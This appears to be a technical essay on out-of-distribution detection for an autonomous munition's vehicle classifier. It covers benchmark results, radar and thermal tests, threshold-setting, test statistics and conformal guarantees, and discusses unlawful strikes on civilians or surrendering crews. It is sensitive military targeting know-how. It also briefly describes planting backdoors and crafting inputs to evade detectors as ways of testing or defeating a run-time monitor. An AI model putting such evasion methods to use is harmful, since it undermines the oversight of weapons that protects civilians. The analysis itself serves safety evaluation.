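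Li and colleagues measured this effect on four networks trained on ImageNet. They computed the principal components, which are the main directions in which the familiar and unfamiliar features vary, and kept only the number that worked best for each collection of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average.

The munition's developers can't choose directions this way, because doing so requires images of the unfamiliar objects. The directions chosen for one collection also made detection worse on others, so developers who tuned their detector on tractors might make it worse at detecting fuel tankers.

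### Feature collapse

Sometimes the network discards the information that distinguishes a new object from the training data, which is called feature collapse. If all ten military vehicles wear similar camouflage, colour doesn't help the classifier tell them apart, and it may learn to ignore colour. It could then give a bright red harvester with a tube on top nearly the same features as a howitzer. A person would spot the difference at once, but a better distance formula or threshold wouldn't help the detector, because the features it receives no longer contain that difference.

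Li and colleagues tested a network that had learned to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a task that does not require features that distinguish cats from dogs. The features it extracted from images of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis method reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

To see how much information larger networks had discarded, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the networks' features to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Even with training examples of the unfamiliar images, which no real detector has, the classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly on difficult collections. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features. That may be slightly too strong, because their classifier could only draw flat boundaries, and a more flexible one might find differences it missed. But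 a more flexible classifier would need even more examples of the unfamiliar objects.

A density model trained on pixels avoids feature collapse, since the red paint is still in the image, but the field and the light can easily outweigh it. A detector that works on features can filter out the scenery but may lose the paint as well. The munition needs a network that ignores the scenery but keeps every property that could distinguish one kind of object from another, including properties that aren't needed to tell its ten classes apart.

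### Detectors built on large pretrained models

One way to get such features is to use a network already trained on a much broader task. A network that has learned to tell thousands of things apart has to keep information about colour, because it sometimes needs colour to do so. Developers can run images of their ten vehicle types through this network and apply the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour method to the resulting features, or fit a full density model to them. Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to the features of a pretrained network to test whether using pixels had caused the earlier failures.

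Broad training helps only if the developers preserve what the network learned from it. If they continue to train the network only on ten military vehicles, it may lose the features that distinguish a harvester from them, and feature collapse could return.

Vision-language models also connect images with words. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. It has one network for images and one for text, trained to place each image close to its caption in a shared feature space. Developers can build a classifier from it without any more training images by writing a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a howitzer". The classifier labels a new image with the description closest to it in that space.

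The closed-world problem returns if the list contains only military vehicles. Suppose an image of a harvester has a similarity of 0.28 with "howitzer" and 0.26 with "tank". CLIP multiplies these values by about 100 before it applies softmax, so with only these two descriptions it classifies the harvester as a howitzer with 88% confidence. If the developers add "combine harvester" to the list and the image has a similarity of 0.33 with it, "combine harvester" gets 99% and "howitzer" gets less than 1%.

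This makes it much easier to prepare for objects outside the target list. To train with sample outliers, the developers needed images of farm machinery, but this method needs only words, and they could add thousands from a dictionary. Some other kind of detector would still have to handle an object that matches none of the words well.

Combining both kinds of model seems promising. In 2025, *COOkeD* combined an ordinary classifier trained on the known classes with two CLIP-based classifiers, and reported more robust detection than methods based on either kind alone. This may work better than the previous section's mixed ensembles because the classifiers differ in training data as well as design.

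Such results may not hold for a munition. Captioned photographs on the internet mostly show objects from the ground, in daylight and in colour. A weapon might look steeply downwards or use a thermal camera, and the words could match the images much less reliably. The larger versions of these models may also need more computing power than a small expendable drone can carry.

### What counts as outside the training data

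With the original ten-class network, the developers could check that their training images contained no harvester. CLIP's training images almost certainly include many harvesters, and OpenAI has not published the collection. The developers want an alarm for anything that is not a permitted target, including objects that appear in CLIP's training data, so they can no longer define it as an alarm for images unlike the training data.

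The developers could define familiarity by the images of the ten vehicles, which they control, and use the pretrained network only to measure resemblance. The harvester would then count as OOD because it isn't close to any of those images. The definition would be clear again, but how well the network measures resemblance would still depend on what it learned from the unlisted data. In the diagram by Hodge and colleagues, M is the region that the model covers, and the developers would no longer know where its edge lies.

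The unlisted data also make test results harder to interpret. Researchers may test a CLIP-based detector on birds or furniture as "new" classes, but the pretrained network has probably seen thousands of captioned pictures of both. A high score then shows that the detector can recognize familiar things missing from its list of known classes, but not how it would handle an object absent from the pretraining data, such as a newly designed vehicle or a tank under an improvised metal cage that hides its outline.

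This distinction may not matter much for a harvester, since the network's knowledge of harvesters is what makes it useful, but it does matter for new or heavily modified vehicles. The developers would have to test such vehicles separately. They could use objects built after the pretraining data were collected, or photograph unusual vehicles with the munition's own camera and keep those images off the internet.

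## What tests show, and why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Nobody can test a detector on every object a munition might meet, so researchers measure how well it separates selected sets of unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Most published results use everyday photographs, and far fewer use thermal or radar images of military vehicles.

### Results on everyday photographs

OpenOOD, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, gives researchers the same test images and trained networks so that they can compare results. Its largest test treats the thousand ImageNet classes as familiar and five other collections as unfamiliar. In the 2023 comparison, the best method reached an average AUROC of 95.7% on the three far-OOD collections and 78.2% on the two near-OOD ones. Applying the same method to a network trained on artificially altered photographs raised the near-OOD average to 82.2%.

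The two groups are not as clear-cut as they sound. With a thousand familiar classes, it is hard to say which new objects resemble them, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the collections by how hard they were for the detectors. Part of the gap between the groups therefore comes from how they were sorted. In a smaller test on CIFAR-100, they sorted by content instead, and the softmax score did slightly better on the images classed as similar (80.3%) than on those classed as dissimilar (77.8%).

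*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) compares twelve methods on the same five ImageNet collections and averages the results over three types of network. The paper's own method measures how much a new image's features would add to the variety within each known class. The table gives the AUROC of this method and two older ones.

| Unfamiliar images | Group | Softmax score | Nearest neighbours | Vendi Novelty Score |
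|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (980 other object categories) | Near | 70.9% | 57.5% | 75.2% |
| NINCO (images checked by hand) | Near | 79.9% | 76.5% | 86.2% |
| iNaturalist (nature photographs) | Far | 88.8% | 84.4% | 96.7% |
| Textures (surface patterns) | Far | 83.6% | 93.7% | 92.0% |
| OpenImage-O (mixed photographs) | Far | 85.2% | 83.6% | 92.6% |

The softmax score dates from 2016, so the first row shows about four points of progress in ten years. On iNaturalist, the gain is almost eight points. The new method's FPR95 is 76% on SSB-hard and 13% on iNaturalist. The detector would be of little use on SSB-hard at that setting, under either meaning of the measure. A harvester among military vehicles is probably closer to SSB-hard than to iNaturalist.

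Large pretrained networks may help, but the early evidence on similar objects is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP was much better than an ordinary ImageNet network on far-OOD images, but they found no clear result on near-OOD images, which are more like the training data. DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, did better than the ordinary network in every comparison once they added a simple classifier. They tested only basic scores on these networks, so more suitable detectors might do better.

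### Adding known objects that look different

These tests use ordinary ImageNet photographs as the familiar images. Zhang and colleagues ran a second version that added altered images of known objects, such as photographs with artificial blur or noise and pictures in other styles. The detector should let all the known objects pass and flag only the new classes. For most methods, the AUROC on near-OOD images fell by more than ten points. The softmax score's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images.

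The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%, once the test included the changed images. It misclassified almost half of the images that the detector was supposed to let pass. The benchmark counts an alarm on any of those images as false, even if the classifier got the image wrong, so some of the detector's measured loss comes from this scoring rule.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a harder test, in which all the images of familiar classes have a changed appearance and the images of new classes are ordinary ImageNet photographs. For the munition, this would mean telling known tanks in snow from a harvester in the same summer light as the training images. Existing detectors had AUROCs between 50% and 69%, so the worst were no better than guessing. The paper's method, which gives more weight to how an object's parts fit together, reached 80.1%.

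That method is slow, though. The full version processes 0.85 to 1.48 images per second, not counting the time it takes to encode the text descriptions it also uses. A munition diving at 50 metres per second would travel 34 to 59 metres while the method processed one image. A faster variant processes 85 images per second but scored only 68.3% on the harder test, about the same as the best existing detectors.

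### Why the best method changes from test to test

The nearest-neighbour method was the best of Pasarkar and Dieng's twelve methods on Textures and the second worst on SSB-hard. A close-up of a surface, as in Textures, contains no recognizable object, so its features may lie far from those of every known class. An unfamiliar animal or tool, as in SSB-hard, shares many parts with known ones, so the network may place its features close to theirs, where a distance method can miss it.

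Which method scores best can therefore depend on the choice of test images. Over all five collections, the softmax score has an average AUROC of 81.7%, compared with 79.1% for nearest neighbours. On Textures and OpenImage-O alone, nearest neighbours leads by 88.7% to 84.4%. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best across their benchmarks, and *TASTE* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from tests that also include corrupted and geometrically distorted images.

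How well a method detects unfamiliar images also depends on the network. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a method called ASH-S on several networks. Its AUROC was 89.7% on ResNet-50, a common older design, and 22.7% on a vision transformer. On the transformer, given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the method therefore usually scored the familiar one as less familiar.

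The failure comes from how ASH-S scales a network's features. It keeps the largest features, sets the rest to zero and multiplies those it kept by e^r, where r is the sum of all the original features divided by the sum of those it kept. Suppose the features are 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the method keeps the first two. Then r is 10/8 = 1.25, and the multiplier is about 3.5. ResNet-50 produces no negative features, so r is always at least 1, but many newer networks do produce them. If the features are 5, 3, −6 and −4, their total is −2 and r is −0.25. The multiplier is then about 0.78, so the method shrinks the features it was designed to amplify.

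Eight of the ten accurate ImageNet networks that Guglielmo and Masana list can produce negative features. Their method replaces each image's feature values with a standard set but keeps the features ranked in the same order. It scored 86.6% on ResNet-50 and 81.5% on the transformer. A developer who upgraded the munition's classifier but kept the old detector could therefore lose the detector's protection, even if the munition encounters the same vehicles as before.

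Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to predict which detectors would suit a network from how tightly it groups the features of each class and how those groups are arranged. They used these measurements to shortlist detectors, developing the procedure on one network design and testing it on another. The shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the single strongest detector.

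That would be useful to a weapon's developers, because the procedure needs no unfamiliar images for the new network. But the tests used small everyday photographs, and the best detector on a shortlist can still be too weak. The shortlist also doesn't show which of its detectors will work best on a harvester.

### Tests on infrared and radar images

In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) used visible and thermal images of eight vehicle types, including a T-72 tank, a self-propelled howitzer, a pickup and a sport vehicle. They trained a network on five randomly chosen types and treated the other three as unknowns. They made three such splits and ran each experiment three times.

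The method adds a yes-or-no classifier for each known vehicle type. The main classifier first picks a type, such as "T-72". The yes-or-no classifier for the T-72 then estimates the probability that the image shows a T-72, and the system marks the vehicle as unknown if that probability is below 90%. In training, this classifier's "no" examples are the other four known types, so it learns to tell a T-72 only from those. A harvester could still pass as a T-72 if it differs from one in ways that those four do not.

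| Distance to the vehicle | Visible, softmax | Visible, new method | Thermal, softmax | Thermal, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 96.1% | 98.6% | 94.3% | 96.3% |
| 2,000 m | 89.4% | 93.3% | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| 3,000 m | 89.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 87.5% |

These AUROCs are much higher than those on SSB-hard. But at 3,000 metres, the new method's results varied with a standard deviation of 7 to 9 points, so its lead of one or two points there is weak evidence that it performs better. Safaei and colleagues also measured how often the method correctly labelled an image as one of the five known types or as "unknown". On visible images, its accuracy fell from 91.7% at 1,000 metres to 81.2% at 3,000 metres, slightly below the 81.8% that an older method, OpenMax, scored at that distance.

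The test was easier than a real attack because Safaei and colleagues cut the vehicles out of the images using position labels that came with the data, whereas a munition's software has to find the vehicle itself. Their averages also weight every confusion equally. A weapon that mistakes an unknown armoured vehicle for a known one may still hit a lawful target, but mistaking a civilian pickup for an armoured vehicle is much more serious. The average AUROC doesn't show how often each mistake happened.

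Lee and Kim tested the Mahalanobis method by training on one group of radar vehicles and using the other as unknowns, and they also swapped the groups. Group A contained a howitzer and four other armoured vehicles, and group B contained two tanks, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. The table gives their results.

| Known group | Training images | AUROC | Known vehicles handled correctly | Unknown vehicles flagged |
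|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 448 | 0.91 | 85% | 80% |
| B | 473 | 0.45 | 86% | 9% |
| A | 1,784 | 0.93 | 99% | 9% |
| A | 180 | 0.85 | 2% | 100% |

The first two rows use almost the same number of training images, and the detector handled about the same share of known vehicles correctly. But when Lee and Kim swapped the groups, the share of unknown vehicles it flagged fell from 80% to 9%. Their alternative, which uses differences between feature lists, raised that share to 35% and the AUROC from 0.45 to 0.63.

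In the third row, Lee and Kim kept the original groups and quadrupled the training data. The AUROC rose slightly, but the detector again missed 91% of the unknown vehicles. They had set the threshold for each type at the largest distance among its training images. If nothing else changes, adding images can only increase that distance or leave it the same, so a few odd training images may have pushed the thresholds too high. With only 180 images, the detector flagged nearly everything, probably because it had fitted the training images too closely. All three detectors trained on group A had an AUROC of at least 0.85.

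Finding the vehicle is a separate problem. In *OSAD*, a study of aircraft in radar images, Xiao, Li and Wang (2024) point out that software trained on known types may treat an unknown object as background, in which case the object never gets an unfamiliarity score. A munition that overlooked a harvester this way would not target it, but could still strike a tank with the harvester standing next to it. Xiao and colleagues report that their method raised average precision on unknown aircraft by 18.36 percentage points, apparently from zero. If so, that is real progress, but the method would still find unknown aircraft very unreliably.

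### Unfamiliar radar images that the classifier got right

Researchers from a US Navy centre, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the company Dynetics tested whether unfamiliar images are the ones a classifier gets wrong. Their paper, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, uses real radar images of ten military vehicle types and simulated images made to match them. Real radar images are expensive to collect, so a developer might well train a weapon's classifier on simulations.

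The researchers trained the networks on 806 simulated images, adding strong random noise to the images during training. They chose the amount of noise by testing the networks on some of the real images. The networks classified 11% to 26% of these correctly without noise, and 73% to 92% with the best amount. The noise presumably made the networks rely less on the clean backgrounds of the simulations.

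They trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting values, and examined four of them closely. They used the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold that would flag about 1% of the noisy simulated images. They then tested it on the same simulated scenes without noise and on the real images, with 1,345 images in each set.

| Network | Clean simulated images flagged | Accuracy, not flagged | Accuracy, flagged | Real images flagged | Accuracy, not flagged | Accuracy, flagged |
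|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 30% | 76.3% | 52.2% |
| B | 92% | 83.2% | 91.7% | 30% | 84.7% | 68.6% |
| C | 48% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 16% | 82.8% | 72.3% |
| D | 91% | 96.1% | 93.2% | 32% | 91.7% | 77.8% |

The detector flagged between 48% and 92% of the clean simulated images, although the networks classified 91% to 99% of that set correctly. Network B was even more accurate on the flagged images than on the others. The networks did worse on the real images, classifying 69% to 87% of them correctly, but the detector flagged only 16% to 32% of that set. A developer who used the number of alarms to judge where the classifier performed poorly would have wrongly picked the simulated images.

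The clean images were unfamiliar because they lacked the noise in the training images, but the lack of noise apparently also made them easier to classify. Similarly, on an unusually clear day, a munition's detector could flag tanks as unfamiliar even though its classifier recognizes them easily.

The researchers conclude that this kind of detection cannot serve as a proxy for a classifier's performance. The table supports this conclusion for comparisons between sets of images. Within the real images, however, the alarms gave some indication of accuracy, which was 10 to 24 points lower on flagged images than on the others. Across all 50 networks, those with fewer alarms on the real images also tended to be more accurate on them (a modest correlation of 0.36). The researchers found no significant correlation for the other radar sets.

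Network A misclassified 417 of the real images, and the detector flagged 194 of these, or 47%. It flagged 47% of the misclassified images for network B, 23% for C and 56% for D. Many alarms were unnecessary. Network D had correctly classified 336 of the 432 real images that raised an alarm.

A smaller test used 114 real images of two known vehicle types, taken from a much steeper angle. The detector flagged 82% to 96% of them, depending on the network. Classification accuracy ranged from 26% on network A to 81% on network D, which also had the most alarms. If a munition encounters a known tank from a new angle, the alarm could therefore go off whether its classifier is usually right or usually wrong.

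The experiment's only unfamiliar inputs were grey-scale photographs of small household-sized items and images of pure noise. The detector flagged all of them, but none resembled the harvester. Lee and Kim's swapped groups better show how hard it can be to spot a new vehicle among similar ones.

### Novelty and error

A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about one that looks familiar. Suppose it tells tanks from howitzers by a single feature, which ranged from 0 to 2 for tanks and from 6 to 8 for howitzers in the training images, and it puts the boundary at 4. A howitzer with a value of 12 is far from all the training data, so the detector raises an alarm, but the classifier labels it correctly. A tank whose damaged turret gives it a value of 7 falls in the middle of the howitzer range, so the classifier labels it a howitzer and the detector raises no alarm.

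Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should look for inputs the model gets wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar. They warn that good results on out-of-distribution tests can give a false impression of safety. These tests may also lead developers to choose the wrong monitor, because the one that is best at finding new objects may not be the best at finding errors.

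Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's results support the last point. Simple scores based on the classifier's probabilities were best at catching misclassified images of known classes on both types of network they studied. Other detectors were best at catching new classes, and which one did best depended on the network and on how different the new images were. A munition's developers might need one score for the harvester and another for the tank in snow.

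Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual detectors don't measure novelty, only whether the classifier is uncertain or its features are unusual. Guérin and colleagues' objection is different and would apply even to a perfect novelty detector, because such a detector would raise alarms for unfamiliar inputs that the classifier handles well. That objection doesn't apply to the harvester, which should raise an alarm for unfamiliar inputs whether or not its classifier handles them well.

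Detecting classifier errors is also not quite the right goal for a weapon's monitor, because some errors matter more than others. If the classifier mistakes a T-62 tank for a T-72 and both are lawful targets on the list, the mistake may not matter. If it mistakes a bulldozer clearing a road for a tank, somebody could die. Judging a monitor by its overall error rate would treat both mistakes equally.

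Some researchers therefore try to predict the harmful outcome directly. Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, point out that an unfamiliar input does not necessarily make a system unsafe. Their monitor for a small racing car predicts where the car will go and warns if a collision is likely. It also adjusts its margin of error based on how accurate its recent predictions were, so it can keep working in unfamiliar conditions.

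This approach could work for some of the munition's risks. For example, software could predict that the munition will leave its permitted area and abort before it does. The approach is much harder to apply to the choice of target. The car's monitor can measure the distance to an obstacle and check a moment later whether its prediction was right. The munition has no instrument that measures whether a vehicle is civilian, and it can't check its prediction before impact. To predict an attack on a civilian vehicle, it would first have to recognize one, which is the task its classifier failed at.

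Developers could instead train a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes from examples of past mistakes. That may work well in conditions the examples cover, but in the first snow of the year, the second model could be as far outside its training data as the classifier.

### Limits on what a detector can learn

Better methods and more data can't remove every failure. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably from familiar examples alone. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar objects can produce the same images.

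In a simplified version of the argument, 10% of howitzer images are blurry and could show either a howitzer or a harvester. The developers have to decide whether the detector should flag these images. In one region, half of all unfamiliar objects also produce such images, while in another region none do. The developers have only howitzer images, so their training data are the same in both cases.

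If both kinds of error count equally, the detector's overall error is the average of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate. The table includes only errors from the blurry group.

| Rule for the blurry images | Error where half of the unfamiliar objects look like this | Error where none of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Flag them | (10% + 0%) / 2 = 5% | (10% + 0%) / 2 = 5% |
| Let them pass | (0% + 50%) / 2 = 25% | (0% + 0%) / 2 = 0% |

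Flagging the images is better in the first region, and letting them pass is better in the second. The developers could not learn which region the munition will fly over by collecting more howitzer images, however many they added. Flagging still leads to errors in the first region, because some howitzers and harvesters look the same in these images.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which learning is possible, so their result does not mean that every detector must fail. Sample outliers, such as images of harvesters, can help, but the next unfamiliar object may overlap with a different part of the training data. A sharper camera or a second sensor might help more than a new scoring formula, because it could separate objects that now look the same.

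### Targets that look familiar but are protected

In all these cases, either the object is new to the classifier or the classifier has given the wrong type, but an attack can also be unlawful when neither is true. Suppose the crew of a T-72 has stopped, climbed out and raised its hands. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender. The classifier labels the tank correctly, and if its training images included many parked T-72s, there is no reason to expect the detector to raise an alarm.

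The same can happen with a civilian in a familiar type of vehicle. Lee and Kim's radar collection includes the ZIL-131, a military truck. If a farmer buys an old one, it has the same shape as the trucks in the training images. If a developer put the ZIL-131 on the target list, the classifier would confidently and correctly identify the farmer's truck as one. But the label doesn't include who is using the truck and for what, which is the information that matters.

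Sometimes the image does show a difference. If a seven-metre tank is 70 pixels long, a white flag half a metre wide is about five pixels wide. A person looking closely might notice it, but the flag could be lost to feature collapse, since a T-72 with a flag still belongs to the class "T-72". To make the munition recognize surrender, the developers would have to train a model on examples of it, and that model would face the same problem with forms of surrender missing from those examples.

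In other cases, the image shows no difference. A truck that carried ammunition in the morning and flour in the afternoon may look identical on both trips. A detector that scores only the image would then have to flag both trips or neither, however good the network is and wherever the threshold is set.

Opponents can also craft inputs that get past a detector, and Zhang and colleagues warn that existing methods are easy to compromise this way. The surrendering crew and the farmer aren't trying to deceive anyone. Their safety would depend on someone who could stop the attack receiving information from outside the image, such as a report of the surrender or knowledge of who uses the road.

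## Setting the threshold and proving that it works

The munition's developers have to set one threshold for its detector before a flight. Lowering it makes the munition abort more attacks on ordinary tanks, but raising it makes the detector miss more harvesters.

Suppose a hypothetical detector's scores form a bell curve for familiar vehicles and another for novel objects, meaning kinds that weren't in the training images. The curves are equally wide, and their peaks are 2.93 standard deviations apart. If the developers accept false alarms on 5% of familiar vehicles, the detector misses 10% of novel objects. Reducing false alarms to 1% raises the share of novel objects missed to 27%.

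That detector would have an AUROC of 98%, which is unusually good. Published results on new objects that resemble familiar ones are often nearer 80%. If the curves were close enough together to give 80%, the detector would miss about two thirds of new objects at the 5% setting.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule for such choices in 1957, for machines that read printed characters. The machine could either name a character or reject it and leave it to a person. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, a rejection costs R and a right answer costs nothing. If the machine's best guess is right with probability p, answering costs (1 − p)E on average, while rejecting always costs R. The machine should therefore reject when (1 − p)E > R, which is the same as:

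p < 1 − R/E

If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a rejection, the machine should answer only when its answer is at least 95% likely to be correct. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9%.

For a machine that sorts letters, E might be the loss from sending a letter to the wrong town, and R a clerk's time. In an attack, E includes the life of the harvester's driver, and R includes any harm a real tank does after it escapes, perhaps to the attacker's own soldiers. There is no agreed way to weigh E against R, so setting the threshold is a moral and military judgement. Who may lawfully make that judgement is a separate question.

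The loss from a rejection also depends on what the munition does next. A referral takes some of an operator's time, while an abort may lose the target and the munition. By Chow's rule, the munition should therefore refer at a lower level of doubt than it aborts. But if jamming cuts the radio link, the munition can only abort. Taken literally, the rule then makes it attack some objects that it would have referred to a human with a working link, when a commander might well want it to abort instead.

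A more basic problem with applying the rule to the harvester is that p has to be the true probability that the answer is right, and the softmax percentage isn't. The developers need the probability that an object with a given unfamiliarity score is novel, which depends partly on how common novel objects are.

Let π be the share of novel objects, M the cost of missing one and A the cost of a needless alarm. If f_new(s) and f_known(s) are the heights of the two bell curves at score s, an alarm is worthwhile when:

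π × f_new(s) × M > (1 − π) × f_known(s) × A

The developers can also start with a threshold and work out how bad each kind of error would have to be to justify it. The table shows this calculation for the made-up detector, assuming that 1% of objects are novel.

| False alarms | Misses | Cost of one miss, in needless alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9% | 610 |
| 10% | 5% | 170 |
| 5% | 10% | 58 |
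| 1% | 27% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 57% | 0.8 |

Developers who never discuss how bad each kind of error is still choose a value in the last column when they set the threshold. If commanders complain about lost attacks and the team cuts false alarms to 0.1%, the team has in effect decided that missing a novel object is less bad than raising one needless alarm.

The right threshold also depends on how common novel objects are in the surroundings. Suppose the developers think a miss is 58 times as bad as a needless alarm. They should then accept a false-alarm rate of 5% where 1% of objects are novel, and about 20% where 10% are.

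### How many alarms are real

A candidate engagement is any object that the munition would attack if no alarm sounded. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 candidates are novel, which makes 100 novel and 9,900 familiar. At the 5% setting, the detector catches 90 of the novel objects and raises false alarms on 495 of the familiar ones. Of its 585 alarms, 90, or about 15%, are for novel objects.

| Share novel | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Misses | Share novel when no alarm sounds |
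|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 100 | 1.2% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. An operator would probably trust it most in the last row, where two alarms in three are real, and might start to dismiss alarms in the first row, where almost all of them are false. But in the last row the munition also attacks 100 novel objects without an alarm, so the proportion of real alarms is a poor guide to the safety of attacks that raise no alarm.

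The 90% catch rate is an average too. Suppose 80 of the 100 novel objects in the middle row are cars and buses, and the other 20 are harvesters. If the detector flags every car and bus but only half the harvesters, it still catches 90 of the 100, and all ten it misses are harvesters.

The developers don't know the share of novel objects in advance, and it will probably rise at harvest time. They can't work it out from the number of alarms alone. That number rises from 585 to 1,350 between the last two rows, but it would also reach about 1,350 if the share stayed at 1% and snow pushed the false-alarm rate from 5% to 12.7%.

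### What a test without misses proves

Suppose testers show the detector n novel objects and it flags every one. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of this would be (1 − m)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any m for which that chance is below 5%. This leaves miss rates up to about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a detector misses none of 300 test objects, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, they need 3,000 objects without a miss. If the detector misses one object, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of objects tested, and the testers need about 470 objects to support the 1% claim. Even a good detector can fail the test, since one with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 objects without a miss.

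This calculation needs independent trials. Three hundred photographs of the same ten harvesters are closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%. The developers also mustn't adjust the detector after a failure and rerun it on the same objects. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, addresses this by requiring testers to withhold an independent test set from the developers. The set must include out-of-distribution samples and share no items with the data that the developers used.

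A withheld test set is still limited to what the testers thought to include. The 3/n limit applies only if the novel objects in the test are a random sample of those the weapon will meet on the battlefield, and no tester can arrange that. Suppose the detector flags all cars and buses but only half of harvesters. If the test set has one harvester among its 300 objects, the detector has a 50% chance of a perfect score. If harvesters make up 40% of the novel objects in the farming district, the detector will miss 20% of the novel objects there.

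The testers can do better by testing each kind separately. To support "below 1%" for ten kinds with 95% confidence overall, they would need clean runs of about 530 objects per kind, or 5,300 in total. The result would then hold for any mixture of those ten kinds. It would not cover an eleventh kind, and it might not hold even within one of the ten if, for example, the harvesters in the test were cleaner or more modern than those in the district.

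The range of operating conditions makes testing harder. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, clutter and enemy behaviour among the relevant factors, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations. For ordinary hardware, testers can often try a few points and interpolate between them. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that this tends to overestimate how predictable machine-learning systems are. A tiny change in the input can change the output sharply, and failures may be scattered throughout the permitted conditions instead of lying at their edges.

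It therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance with different methods. For the worst case, testers search for failures, using the result of each test to choose the next. This search could find a particular harvester, seen from a particular angle, that the detector misses. It doesn't give a miss rate, though, because the testers looked for cases likely to fail instead of taking a random sample.

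Formal methods, which use mathematical proof, can show that some classes of problem will not occur and so make part of the testing unnecessary, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), an information centre sponsored by the Pentagon. The developers could perhaps prove that an alarm always stops the dive. To prove that every harvester raises an alarm, they would need a mathematical definition of what harvesters look like, which would let them identify harvesters largely without the detector.

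The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, concluded that AI models "cannot robustly detect if data are OOD". It nevertheless suggested a useful way to test a run-time monitor, which is to make the model fail deliberately and check whether the monitor detects the failure. Its example uses a simulated backdoor. In a real backdoor attack, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that a hidden trigger later makes the model fail. The munition's testers could similarly test the detector on objects that they already know the classifier gets wrong, since those are the cases where the detector is needed.

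### A threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a guarantee without assuming bell curves or any other shape for the scores. For the munition's detector, it works like this:

1. The developers set aside n images of familiar vehicles that the network never trained on.
2. They compute the unfamiliarity score of each. These are the calibration scores.
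3. In flight, the detector scores the new image and counts how many calibration scores are at least as high.
4. It adds 1 to that count and divides by n + 1. The result is the image's p-value.
5. If the p-value is at or below a chosen level α, it raises an alarm.

With 999 calibration images and α = 5%, an alarm sounds if the new image ranks among the 50 most unfamiliar of all 1,000 images. If the new image shows a familiar vehicle under the same conditions as the calibration images, it is equally likely to take any place in that ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The developers need at least 19 calibration images for α = 5% and 99 for α = 1%, because with fewer the p-value can never be as low as α.

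The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. With one set of 999 images, the real false-alarm rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. With 99 images, it could be from about 2% to 10%. The guarantee also averages over vehicle types. If nine in ten vehicles are of a common type with a 2.5% false-alarm rate, a rare type could have a rate of 27.5% and the overall rate would still be 5%. Developers can prevent this by calibrating each type separately, if they have enough images of the rare ones.

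All of this assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration images and the new one together would make no statistical difference. Lin and colleagues, who built the safety monitor for a small racing car, point out that time series and out-of-distribution inputs both violate this assumption. A change of season can violate it too. If the developers collected all 999 calibration images in summer, the false-alarm rate for tanks in snow could be far above 5%. The Navy and Air Force researchers had a similar problem with their radar detector. They set its threshold to flag 1% of simulated images, but it flagged a far larger share of real ones.

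The procedure doesn't guarantee a maximum miss rate, because it uses no images of novel objects and so can't show how they score. If the developers replaced the unfamiliarity score with a random number, the false-alarm rate would still be at most 5%, but the detector would miss 95% of harvesters. A supplier could still truthfully advertise a mathematically guaranteed error rate, because the guarantee covers false alarms.

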